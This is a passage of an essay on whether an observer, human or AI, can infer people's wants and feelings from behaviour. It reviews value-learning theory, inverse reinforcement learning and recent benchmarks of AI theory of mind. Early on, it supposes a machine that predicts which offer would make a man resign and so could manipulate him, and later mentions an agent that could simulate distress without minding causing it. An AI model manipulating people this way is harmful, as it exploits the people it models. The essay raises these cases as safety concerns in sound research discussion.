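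A better reason for the conjecture is that people have to decide what counts as a flaw. Most of us would call paying more for better chocolate a preference and paying more because of a social security number a mistake. Even perfect knowledge of the purchases wouldn't settle where to draw the line, and people draw it in different places. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the line is a matter of judgement, a reasonable pair contains information that the behaviour lacks.

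The problem of reversed wants doesn't depend on the conjecture. A physicist could also write a theory with two minus signs that cancel, but this wouldn't matter to her because she only wants the right predictions. But the walker's helper needs to know which sign is right, because the sign determines whether to carry him to A or to B.

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could invent a language in which the reasonable pair is the single symbol "0" and every other pair is enormously long. They exclude such languages as unreasonable and require that operations like reversing a sign take only a few symbols. But a human brain might use a language of the kind they exclude, one in which "she is embarrassed" is very short and "she wants everything she avoids" is very long. Evolution would then have given us a language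 that solves the problem. A machine with a general-purpose language would lack this advantage unless it got something equivalent elsewhere.

### What the machine would still be able to do

The proof does not limit prediction. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person will do in every situation, and ask what else she can conclude. The paperclip machine could therefore know exactly which offer would make a man resign without being able to tell whether he wants his job or hates it. Manipulating him takes only prediction, while helping him also requires knowing what is good for him, so the proof offers little comfort to people who worry about machines with good models of human psychology.

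In practice, no observer knows an agent's whole policy, meaning how it would act in every situation, so prediction has its own difficulties. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take in new situations when the observer is unsure how the agent pictures the world. Two commuters may walk down the same street to the station every morning, one because she thinks it is the shortest way and the other because she thinks the park is locked. If someone tells them the park is open, they will behave differently from each other.

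The theorem is about wants, but feelings depend partly on wants, as in the game-show model. An observer who has the walker's wants backwards will therefore expect him to be miserable when he reaches A. If he smiles, she can suppose that he smiles when he is miserable. She needs an assumption about smiles to rule this out, just as she needed one about steps.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as rational and which wants are likely. They point out that people constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a later post by Armstrong, calls the general problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because people make such similar assumptions about one another.

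A reasoner with a different kind of brain could still share some of our assumptions, because some can be stated in a sentence. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong discusses the assumption that when people say they regret something, they do. If the walker gets to A and says that he wishes he hadn't come, this assumption favours the view that he was trying to get away and did it badly. The assumption that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want would rule out an agent whose wants are all reversed. A reader replied to Armstrong that a learner could deduce a good deal if it assumed that human values are simple and that people are fairly good at fulfilling them.

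Nobody knows how many sentences a reasoner would need to infer human goals. Ruling out the three degenerate pairs is easy, but the method that produces them also produces mixtures, such as a man who pursues his goals sensibly from Monday to Saturday and wants nothing on Sundays. People also lie about regret. Armstrong warns in *other versions of no free lunch in value learning* that programmers who correct a "bug" in such a system are often putting in their own preferences, and that nobody could deduce human theory of mind just by observing humans. But he adds that the important question is how far these claims are true, and whether a little supervision would be enough. A machine could find many suitable sentences in human books, but to use them it must assume that the writers generally meant what they wrote.

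Simulation theorists can reply that the observer's own case is a different kind of evidence. Someone who walks towards a café knows, without watching herself, that she wants coffee. If she assumes that others are like her, she has the missing information for everybody. People may well get their assumptions about others this way, but once someone has put those assumptions into words, a machine that has never wanted coffee could use them too.

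Another way around the theorem is to examine a person's internal workings as well as their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he is playing as if he held the one hand that would beat it, and she decides to match his bet. She may want his money and trust the odds of her hand winning. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and trust her impression that he has the better cards. In the first case, her mind might run a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if the chance is above 50%. In the second, the program might estimate that chance from Bob's manner and match the bet if it is below 50%. Anyone who could read the program would know which motive she had.

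We would normally find out whether Alice wants love or money by watching how she responds when Bob flirts with her. Armstrong replies that this also relies on our assumptions about people. There could be an Alice who wants love but always acts exactly like one who wants money, though she wouldn't be human by our standards.

A reasoner that looked inside a brain would still need to know what its parts mean, and the parts aren't labeled. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the brain and AI safety, asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of a brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it wouldn't, unless one also had a rule for reading beliefs and preferences off the model. Armstrong had hoped to find the rules people use by studying how they interpret each other. A commenter objected that this was no easier than finding people's preferences directly, because the theorem applies to both. Armstrong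 agreed, but thought both were possible.

### When the assumptions about people are wrong

In practice, researchers give their programs a simple model of how people choose and hope that it is close enough. The most common models are perfect rationality and the noisy version with β. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before an observer draws wrong conclusions about what the person wants. Two years later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they reported that very small errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred wants. The man who drove towards his old address out of habit is an example.

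When people's behaviour doesn't follow the model a program assumes, the program may give no sign that anything is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the calculation still gives a definite answer, which may not be what those people want. The second half of Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem raises the same worry. Any planner that could produce the behaviour at all will do so for some reward function, so an observer who assumes the wrong planner can usually still find wants that fit the behaviour.

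An accurate model of people's flaws can make sparse evidence more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone near a hole who can choose between two rewards. A rational person would keep away from the hole whichever reward he preferred, so an observer would learn nothing about his preference. An optimist would take the risk and go for the reward he likes more. An observer who knew he was an optimist could infer his preference from that one move, while one who thought he was rational would have to explain it some other way.

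A program could instead learn people's flaws and their wants together. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, introducing a reissue of a post by Armstrong, summed up its answer as "Not without more assumptions". Shah and three colleagues then tested the idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), replacing the fixed model of planning with one that could adjust itself to the demonstrator's biases. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong one, but the adjustable planner planned less well than the exact one it replaced, and this loss was much larger than the gain. They concluded that programs would need some knowledge of known human biases for the foreseeable future. Better software might overcome this practical limitation, but the theorem would still hold.

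More recent work builds in specific facts about people. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) concerns robots that learn from human demonstrations. A person showing a robot how to carry a cup may think about not spilling it and forget to keep it away from the laptop. The robot asks for a second demonstration that attends to what the first neglected. It then assumes that both demonstrations express the same wants, but gives the person a high β for whatever the instructions mentioned and a low one for the rest. This amounts to adding one assumption about human attention. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) addresses the list of possible goals, which researchers had to supply in the experiments with mazes and food trucks. Its program assumes a planner of limited rationality and writes its own descriptions of what a demonstrator intends, as short pieces of code. The list is therefore open-ended,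 though somebody still had to choose the vocabulary of the code.

All of these methods assume that people have something like a reward function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges this, arguing that people hold values they can't measure on a single scale and construct many of their preferences as they go along. If that is right, a man asked whether he would rather see his brother or keep his job may not have had a preference before the question. An observer, human or not, could then fail to find his preference because it didn't exist yet.

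### Would a machine use itself as the model?

A machine that learns about the world might end up using itself as a model for people without anyone planning it. Beren Millidge argues for something close to this in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, a 2023 post that he calls speculative. He describes a system with a world model, which compresses sensory input, and a reward model, which learns to predict how good or bad a situation will be. He thinks the brains of mammals and birds also have both parts. The system can't experience every situation, so the reward model has to extend what it has learned to similar ones.

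A good world model will use much the same internal code for "I am in pain" as for "she is in pain", because pain is a useful concept whoever has it. Keeping separate copies of every concept for oneself and for others would take at least twice as much storage and data. A reward model that has learned to score one's own pain as bad will also score her pain as somewhat bad, because the two codes are so close. If this is right, empathy did not need to evolve separately, and it should be stronger towards creatures more like oneself. Millidge says studies of people find this, and he also cites rats that refuse to pull a lever for food if doing so shocks another rat.

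*Against empathy-by-default* (Byrnes, 2024) argues that learning does not produce lasting empathy by default. Tofu and feta look alike, but liking tofu doesn't make people go on liking feta, because the reward model learns the difference after one bite. It can also learn to distinguish eating tofu from watching a friend eat it, since only eating it is tasty and filling. A baby who loves hugs may feel pleased for a moment when someone else gets one, but no reward follows and the feeling soon disappears. Adults do feel for others, so Byrnes thinks evolution must have added something to prevent this correction. When he raised the objection under Millidge's post, Millidge answered that people do lose some empathy as they get used to seeing others suffer, and that the brain may turn what is left into sympathy or spite, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy.

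Byrnes's objection is convincing about rewards, because a system that learns from rewards will notice when they don't arrive. As he acknowledges, it doesn't apply to the shared concepts, because the idea of tofu, for example, is the same whoever is eating it. He believes in "empathetic simulation by default", meaning putting oneself in another's place with any motive or none, as a torturer might.

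Millidge thinks mind-reading is separate from empathy and easier to explain. A system that tracks what other agents want and believe will predict events much better than one that doesn't, so any world model with enough capacity and data should learn to do it. He gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis and acts to maximise its reward. It could simulate your distress perfectly and not mind causing it. Both men expect a capable learner to read minds, but they disagree about whether it would care about what it inferred.

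They leave open how much of itself such a machine could reuse when it reads people. A commenter on Millidge's post expects a system with limited data and computing power to use its own model for other agents, with small corrections. That would work if the machine plans roughly as people do and only has to learn that they get tired. But if it lacks an emotion, it would have no model of its own to correct. Another commenter points out that an AI shares none of our physiology or evolutionary history, and may therefore learn to model humans separately from itself. Reusing its own model could also lead the machine to repeat the dog owners' mistake, for example by taking a person's hesitation for calculation because it hesitates when it is calculating.

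Millidge predicts that models trained among other agents will develop something like the macaques' grasping cells, which respond to an action whoever performs it. Researchers could test this, but the other agents would probably be built much like the learner, so a positive result wouldn't show that the same concepts fit people.

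## How well do AI systems read minds from sparse cues?

Most AI systems in wide use learned from human writing and pictures. They are built differently from people, but they trained on far more records of human life than anyone could read. Researchers have given these systems several of the tests they use on people, including the animated triangles.

### The triangles as sixteen stills

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave the twelve Frith-Happé films to nine vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. The nine included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model described what happened in each film, and the researchers graded the descriptions on the usual scale from 0 to 5 for how much intention they attributed to the triangles. On the theory-of-mind films, the models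 averaged 2.31, while the typical adults used for comparison had averaged 4.3.

That comparison group did unusually well. In the studies that Morales-Bader and colleagues compared, people's average scores on these films ranged from 2.73 to 3.80. Four of the nine models scored within that range, between 2.9 and 3.1, while Grok 4.3 scored 1.0. The models also distinguished less sharply than people between kinds of film. They averaged 0.92 on triangles drifting at random, where people's averages ranged from 0.12 to 0.47.

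For each clip of about twenty seconds, the models saw sixteen frames laid out in a grid as a single picture, so more than a second passed between one frame and the next. Most of the sudden changes in speed and direction that make a dot look alive to people would fall between frames. When the frames were numbered, five of the nine models attributed the most intention to the theory-of-mind films, less to the goal-directed ones and least to the random ones. No model did so without the numbers. The people in the comparison group had watched the triangles move, and we don't know how well they would have done with sixteen stills.

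Two further checks on four of the models suggest that they made little use of the movement they could have recovered. These four averaged 2.65 on the theory-of-mind films and 2.56 when the researchers reversed the frames without telling them. Their descriptions fitted the intended story about equally poorly both times. By contrast, viewers of Heider and Simmel's film told very different stories when it ran backwards. With just one frame from each film, the four models still averaged 1.96. They were probably responding in part to the look of the picture, with its two triangles and an enclosure, and to what people usually say about such pictures.

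Three other language models scored every description. Like human graders, they were told which story each film was meant to tell. Their scores were within half a point of human graders' scores on 14 published examples, but no human graded the nine models' descriptions.

Tests with point-light films have a similar limit. In *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) asked six models to choose which of three labels fitted each of 158 films of a single person. The models were right 34% to 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and 93% for two people who took the test. But each model received only eight consecutive frames, 128 pixels square, from the middle of the film. At 30 frames a second, that is about a quarter of a second of movement.

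Kadambi and colleagues mention the view that such failures come from having no body. People born without arms could still name half of the arm actions from dots, which makes this doubtful as a full explanation. Differences between models also count against it. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) reports that one version of Google's Gemini mistook a point-light figure for a constellation, while two others were much better at recognising a body, although none of the three has one. Turning the image by 20 degrees still disrupted every model in that test, so even the better ones had learned something narrower than what a human body looks like.

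Ordinary video gives a model many more cues, but *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) tested 27 models and found a gap between them and humans there too. It also checked whether seven of the models could recognise something in the video that they needed for the answer. Six of them passed these checks 70% to 86% of the time but scored at least 32 percentage points lower on the questions themselves. The stronger models often recognised what mattered and still drew the wrong conclusion from it.

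### What the director can see

Zhang and colleagues gave the same nine models the Director Task, which tests whether someone can act on another person's view of a scene. A picture shows three blocks of different sizes on a table, with a figure called the director on the far side. A partition hides one block from him. If the hidden block is the largest and the director says "move the largest block", he must mean the medium one, because that is the largest one he can see.

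The models correctly identified which blocks the director could see 71% of the time. When the researchers asked which block to move, without letting the models reason in writing first, they were right 12% of the time, and on 78% of trials they picked the block hidden from the director. Seven of the nine models got none of the twelve scenes right, Claude Opus 4.7 got one, and Gemini 3.0 Pro got all twelve. The researchers then repeated the task with seven of the models, either removing the partition or moving the director to the near side. All seven got at least 11 of 12 scenes right, so they could identify the blocks and interpret "largest" correctly.

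People make this mistake too. In an earlier study of a similar task, adults reached 24% of the time for the object that only they could see, and children of about six did so 52% of the time.

The models did better when the researchers split the question in two, asking first what the director could see and then which block to move. Their average score rose from 12% to 59%. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from getting no scenes right to getting all twelve, though GPT-5.4 still got none. So most of the models could work out something about the director's view, but didn't use it unless they were asked about it first.

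A model that ignores the director and looks for the largest block in the picture will make exactly this error. The error could also suggest that the models are simulating the director, since it resembles that of a person who uses her own view as a stand-in for somebody else's, but the first explanation is simpler.

### Knowing what others know

Language models that work only with text do better at keeping track of beliefs. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 of them on a game designed to be unlike anything in their training data. The model plays with a teammate, B, against C and D. It reads a short account of who entered or left a room and what they put where, then learns which player will have to name the contents of a container. It can tell or ask a player something, which loses half a point, or pass, which loses nothing. A correct answer earns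 the team a point.

In one example, B puts an apple in a bag and leaves. D then moves the apple to a box and puts a ball in the bag. If B is about to answer a question about the bag, the model should give up half a point to tell him about the ball. If B had stayed in the room, the model should pass.

Models released before mid-2025 did no better than chance on any of the tasks when they had to answer without written reasoning. The most recent models matched the ten human players at judging what others knew. They did worse when a scenario contained more changes of belief, but extra events that changed nobody's beliefs didn't reliably affect their performance. This is what one would expect if they were tracking beliefs and could only track a limited number.

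The models failed when the question was about their own knowledge. Suppose a model's character puts a stapler in a bag and leaves the room while other players stay inside. Somebody may have moved the stapler, so if the model will have to answer, it should ask its teammate. Without written reasoning, a group of fairly successful models were 89% accurate on whether the teammate knew and 53% accurate on whether they themselves knew. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. When Ackerman asked them directly who knew what, they were right about the teammate 95% of the time and about themselves 61% of the time. People did about equally well on questions about themselves and their teammates. When the models could reason in writing first, the best were nearly perfect at everything.

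If these models judge what a teammate knows by consulting their own knowledge and adjusting it, they should be at least as good at judging what they know themselves. They are much worse at it, so that form of simulation is unlikely to explain their success with teammates. Ackerman's test doesn't rule out Gordon's version of simulation, in which people run their own decision-making on pretend beliefs, because they can do this without being able to report what they know. Nobody has shown that the models simulate in this way.

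Apart from the distinction between self and other, the two tasks also differ in what the text includes. The text describes everything that happens in the room while the model's character is there, including whatever the teammate missed, but leaves out what happens there while the character is outside. A model judging its own knowledge therefore has to allow for events the text doesn't mention, which may be difficult for a system that learned by predicting text from text. Children also seem to learn this late. Ackerman cites a study in which a similar ability appeared only after the age of five.

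Companies train chatbots to be careful about claiming to have minds. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) compares models that have had such safety training with versions in which researchers had disabled the habit of refusing requests. The altered versions attributed minds in a more humanlike way. As the title indicates, theory of mind didn't depend on these attributions, so a chatbot's denial that it has a mind is a poor guide to how well it can read other minds.

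### Playing against a copy

Simulation should work best when the other mind is an exact copy. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (*Beyond Sally-Anne*, 2026) in effect tested this by having 14 models each play a word game with a copy of itself. Each copy received a profession and the same four words, and the two had to choose the same word without communicating.

Suppose one copy is a baker, the other is a chemist, and the words are "oven", "molecule", "mixture" and "time". If both know each other's profession, they should meet at "mixture", which suits both. If only the baker knows the other's profession, she should pick "molecule", because the chemist has no reason to think of baking. If neither knows, they should ignore their professions and choose "time", the common word that has nothing to do with either. The instructions always state who knows the other's profession.

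Gemini 3.1 Pro was right almost every time in the first two situations, but it struggled when neither player knew the other's profession, unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. With most of the other models, both players chose the expected word 20% to 30% of the time when only one knew the other's profession. Two players choosing at random would do so about 6% of the time (¼ × ¼), so these models did much better than chance but were still unreliable. In their written reasoning, they often treated their own private knowledge as if both players shared it.

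Most of the 14 models were small, and they were not the strongest of 2026. Still, each was paired with a copy of itself that differed only in its instructions, so it only had to work out what it would choose under the other player's instructions. Being alike was not enough, because a model that mixes up the two sets of instructions simulates its partner with the wrong inputs, even though both make decisions in the same way. Stich and Nichols's critics made the same point about people who fail to predict the behaviour of lottery-ticket holders.

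An observer can also try to read an opponent from only a list of past moves. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two games. In one, an employee decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adjusted to its estimate of what the player expected. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less, but they improved when told to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

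Better mindreading can't explain why DeepSeek and Gemini improved. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, yet both earned more than before. GPT-4.1 did predict the employer better than chance. The players who did best were generally those who changed their choices most often, so the instruction may have helped by making the models less repetitive.

In the other game, rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to increasingly sophisticated opponents and did better than people. These opponents were also programs, but the researchers had told the human players that they were playing a real person. That may have put the players at a disadvantage by leading them to expect human habits.

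### Reading emotions

Models have scored well on some standard tests of recognising emotion. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024) calls Reading the Mind in the Eyes one of the most widely used tests of theory of mind. People taking it see photographs of the area around someone's eyes and choose the word that best describes the person's state of mind. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) reports that GPT-4o averaged 90%, compared with 71% for 17,680 people. GPT-4o also scored 83% on a version with more racially varied faces. According to the paper's title, the "wisdom of crowds" beats the AI, meaning that people do better when researchers combine their answers. Combining judges' answers also helped in the thin-slice studies.

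A high score on the eyes test shows agreement with other people's impressions. The test's designers took the photographs from magazines and used judges' agreement to set the right answers, without asking the people pictured what they felt. Language models are trained on many descriptions of faces, so they are well placed to learn what people generally say about narrowed eyes. The test can't measure whether they would recognize when the general opinion is wrong.

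*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) compared models with people on recognising six emotions, including anger, fear and surprise. GPT-4o was right 83% of the time and people 67%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 40% of the time. Neither model has a human body, so the difference between them must come from something else, such as their training.

Some researchers now want to test whether a model knows why a person feels something. *From Surface to Depth* (2026) warns that models may only link visible signs to labels, such as a smile to happiness. It compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his questioner for signs of when to stop tapping his hoof. The paper introduces training examples and a benchmark that grades, on six dimensions, a model's account of how the person evaluates what has happened. These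 evaluations resemble the appraisals in Houlihan and colleagues' model of the game show. The researchers report that models became more reliable when they learned to reason from what they see to how the person evaluates the situation. Better explanations should help most when the visible sign is misleading, as when someone smiles politely at bad news.

### Where the knowledge comes from

A model can pass a test because its training data included the questions. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a review by Keller and Eisenmann (2026), describes this criticism of a well-known 2024 study in which GPT-4 did as well as people on false-belief tasks like the one about Maxi's chocolate. Those tasks had been in print for decades and were probably in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 scored lower when researchers wrote new questions, about ten percentage points below people on one set and about level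 with six-year-olds on another.

Small changes to familiar questions also caused errors. In one standard task, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, so someone who reads the label will wrongly believe it holds chocolate. If the bag is transparent, she can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still said she believed there was chocolate inside. In 2025 Pi and colleagues traced many such mistakes to the model's grasp of the physical world, because it had not inferred that anyone can see into a transparent bag. Stating this corrected many of the errors. These were older models, but tests can still be too easy. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found that a model could solve several popular theory-of-mind benchmarks by shortcuts. After the questions that allowed this were removed, models trained to reason through the rest did better on altered versions and on other tests.

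New questions, like those in Ackerman's game, solve the problem of memorised tests, but they don't remove the bigger confound that the models learned about people in general from text that people wrote. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding in AI Models* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) gives the example of a Llama model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who took in 30,000 words a day would need about a million years to get through that much. Much of that text describes what people did, why they did it and how they felt.

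Recent language models match people at judging what others know, at least in text, without having a human brain, body or childhood. So an observer doesn't need to be like us in those ways if it has plenty of data about people. But when such a model reads a short scenario, nearly everything it uses comes from training on the equivalent of a million years of reading. Its success is therefore very weak evidence about whether an observer built unlike us could learn to read people from a few clips.

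A defender of simulation could say that training on human text makes a model more like a human. To predict what a person will write next, a model may have to reproduce something of how people plan and argue, and it could then use this to read others. That is possible, but the similarity would itself have come from the data. The model would resemble people in general design, without having a body or, as far as anyone knows, emotions.

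The four possible combinations of build and data show where evidence is missing:

| | Much experience of people | Little experience of people |
|---|---|---|
| **Built like people** | Human adults | Young infants, though they may inherit some of their prior |
| **Built unlike people** | Language and vision-language models | Small networks trained on moving shapes |

The necessity claim is that nothing built differently from people could read them as well from as little evidence. The right-hand column is the relevant one for this claim, and the studies in it have mostly tested whether a learner can infer the goals of simple shapes.

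### Learners that start with shapes

In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a neural network to predict what artificial agents would do in a small grid world. Its structure encouraged it to represent each agent's hidden mental states. The work was an early sign that a machine could learn to anticipate agents by watching them, without any human text. But Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues point out in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) that the test episodes came from the same distribution as the training episodes. Success on such a test could therefore reflect familiarity with one particular set of agents rather than a general idea of what agents are like.

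The Baby Intuitions Benchmark tests for the general idea by adapting experiments on infants. A machine first learns from many background episodes. In each test it watches eight short scenes of a simple shape moving around a grid, followed by two possible endings. One ending looks much like the earlier scenes but makes no sense as that agent's behaviour, and the other looks less familiar but makes sense. A machine passes if it rates the senseless ending as more surprising. Infants show the same surprise by looking at that ending for longer.

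In one test a shape goes to the same object eight times, and the object is always in roughly the same place. The experimenters then swap that object with another one. The shape should go to the new place if it wanted the object, and to the old place if it wanted the place. Both explanations fit the eight scenes equally well, so by Bayes' rule the scenes don't change an observer's odds between them. Infants expect the shape to follow the object, so they must bring that expectation to the test, whether they inherited it or acquired it in their first months.

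Other tests measure whether a machine expects a shape to take the direct path once a barrier is gone, or to go for its second choice when a wall surrounds its favourite. Another measures whether the machine understands that a shape collects a key only because a locked barrier blocks its goal. The benchmark also includes agents that take pointless detours from the start. Infants form no expectations about these agents, so a machine that expects every agent to be efficient also fails.

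The neural networks that Gandhi and colleagues tried did not reason like infants. In a later comparison, which Treger and Ullman summarise, infants expected agents to go for objects, while the AI models often expected them to go for places. A different kind of program did better, and was presented as a solution in the title of *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022). Programs of this type usually assume, like the inverse planner in the maze experiments, that agents have goals and pursue them fairly efficiently.

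This is some of the best evidence that an observer without a human body, human emotions or a library of human writing can infer goals from a few seconds of movement. But programmers who already knew what agents are like gave the program its prior. The benchmark also treats infants' expectations as the right answers. A network that expects the shape to return to the same place guesses differently from us but makes no logical error.

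### Giving a learner the idea of a goal

Treger and Ullman asked how much a learner gains from having a concept that infants acquire early. Their program was given simple pictures of an actor below two objects and predicted whether the actor would go left or right. People and animals went back to the same object even after it had changed places, while things like suitcases went back to the same side. One version of the program received a label saying whether the actor was animate, while the other had to learn the distinction from the examples.

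With 320 training examples, the version with the label scored perfectly, while the version without it reached about 80%. Four times as many examples raised the second version only to 87%. The label came without explanation, so the program had to learn what it implied, but it no longer had to work out which actors belonged together, which was most of the problem.

A later experiment used the idea of a goal. The program saw an actor who always preferred one object, such as a girl who always chose the cake. One version received the description "girl with goal cake". It was perfect after about 20 rounds of training and stayed so with new actors and goals, while the other version reached about 82%. This shows how useful it is to know someone's goal, but the description stated the goal, so the program didn't have to infer it. It only had to learn that an actor with a goal goes to it.

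The most informative experiment gave both versions the same evidence, including two extra pictures that showed whether the actor moved on its own at the start. One version first used 320 examples to learn to tell animate actors from inanimate ones by this cue, then learned to predict where they would go. The other learned everything at once. The version that learned in stages was nearly perfect after 640 more examples, while the other reached about 60% with 640 examples and 85% with the largest set. So a concept can reduce the data a learner needs, even when the learner must first learn the concept, provided somebody has chosen a good concept to teach.

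Treger and Ullman built these programs from BLIP and BERT, two networks already trained on human pictures and text. But the programs began at chance, and they got similar results when the researchers replaced the words with arbitrary codes, so the earlier training probably didn't supply the answers.

Eight vision-language models and 200 adults were also asked the question. Each person watched one video. In some videos, a girl or an animal walked to one of two objects, and in others a pendulum knocked something like a ball towards one of them. The two objects then changed places. The expected answer was that the girl or animal would go to the same object in its new place, and that the ball would go in the same direction as before.

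| Expected answers, out of 100 | Girl or animal | Ball or other thing |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 81 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 |

Qwen 3.5 Plus did at least as well as people on both. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly expected the girl, like the ball, to repeat her path. The four other models were mostly close to chance or below it. So some systems trained on human data can now make the distinction that earlier networks missed, but a large amount of human data doesn't guarantee it. Treger and Ullman find it striking that babies of six to nine months score about 75% on a similar task with a tiny fraction of the training.

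### An experiment that would separate build from data

To find out whether a learner's similarity to people matters when evidence is scarce, researchers would have to vary its design and its training data separately. They could start by training a system on a large dataset from which people and their writing have been removed. The remaining data might include landscapes, weather, animals, and artificial agents pursuing goals in simulated worlds. They would then show the system ten, a hundred and a thousand clips of people, and measure after each stage how well it predicted what new people would do and what they later said they had felt.

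A second learner would have the same data but be built more like us. It might control a simulated body with arms and joints, or have signals that, somewhat like pain and fear, interrupt what it is doing and change what it does next. If the necessity claim is right, this learner should need far fewer clips than the first to reach the same score. The advantage might be small for goals and large for feelings, so the experiment should score the two separately.

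The second learner could also do better just because its engineers built in facts about fear when they decided what sets off its fear-like signal and what the signal leads to. A third learner should therefore receive the same facts as written assumptions, with no fear-like signal of its own. If it did as well as the second, the facts would have been enough. If it did worse, having the fear-like state would be contributing something that the written facts left out.

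Filtering the data would be difficult. Kumar and Garrabrant, whose proposal for AI without human models would need learners like these, admit that some information about people leaks into tasks that seem unrelated. A photograph of an empty kitchen can suggest how tall its owners are and that they eat together. The researchers could measure this leakage by asking the system questions about people before it had seen any clips. They would also have to test its understanding of feelings without words at first, because emotion words come from the data they had removed. Perhaps they could have it choose which of two endings a person would find worse.

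*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) proposes a more practical experiment, varying the kinds of text a model learns from to see which improve its theory of mind. Researchers could, for example, train one model without novels and another without conversations. The paper also raises the question of whether theory of mind appears while a model is learning to predict text, or only later, when people rate its answers and developers adjust it to suit them. Such results would show which human records help a model learn the most about minds, but not what it would learn without any, because people wrote all the texts.
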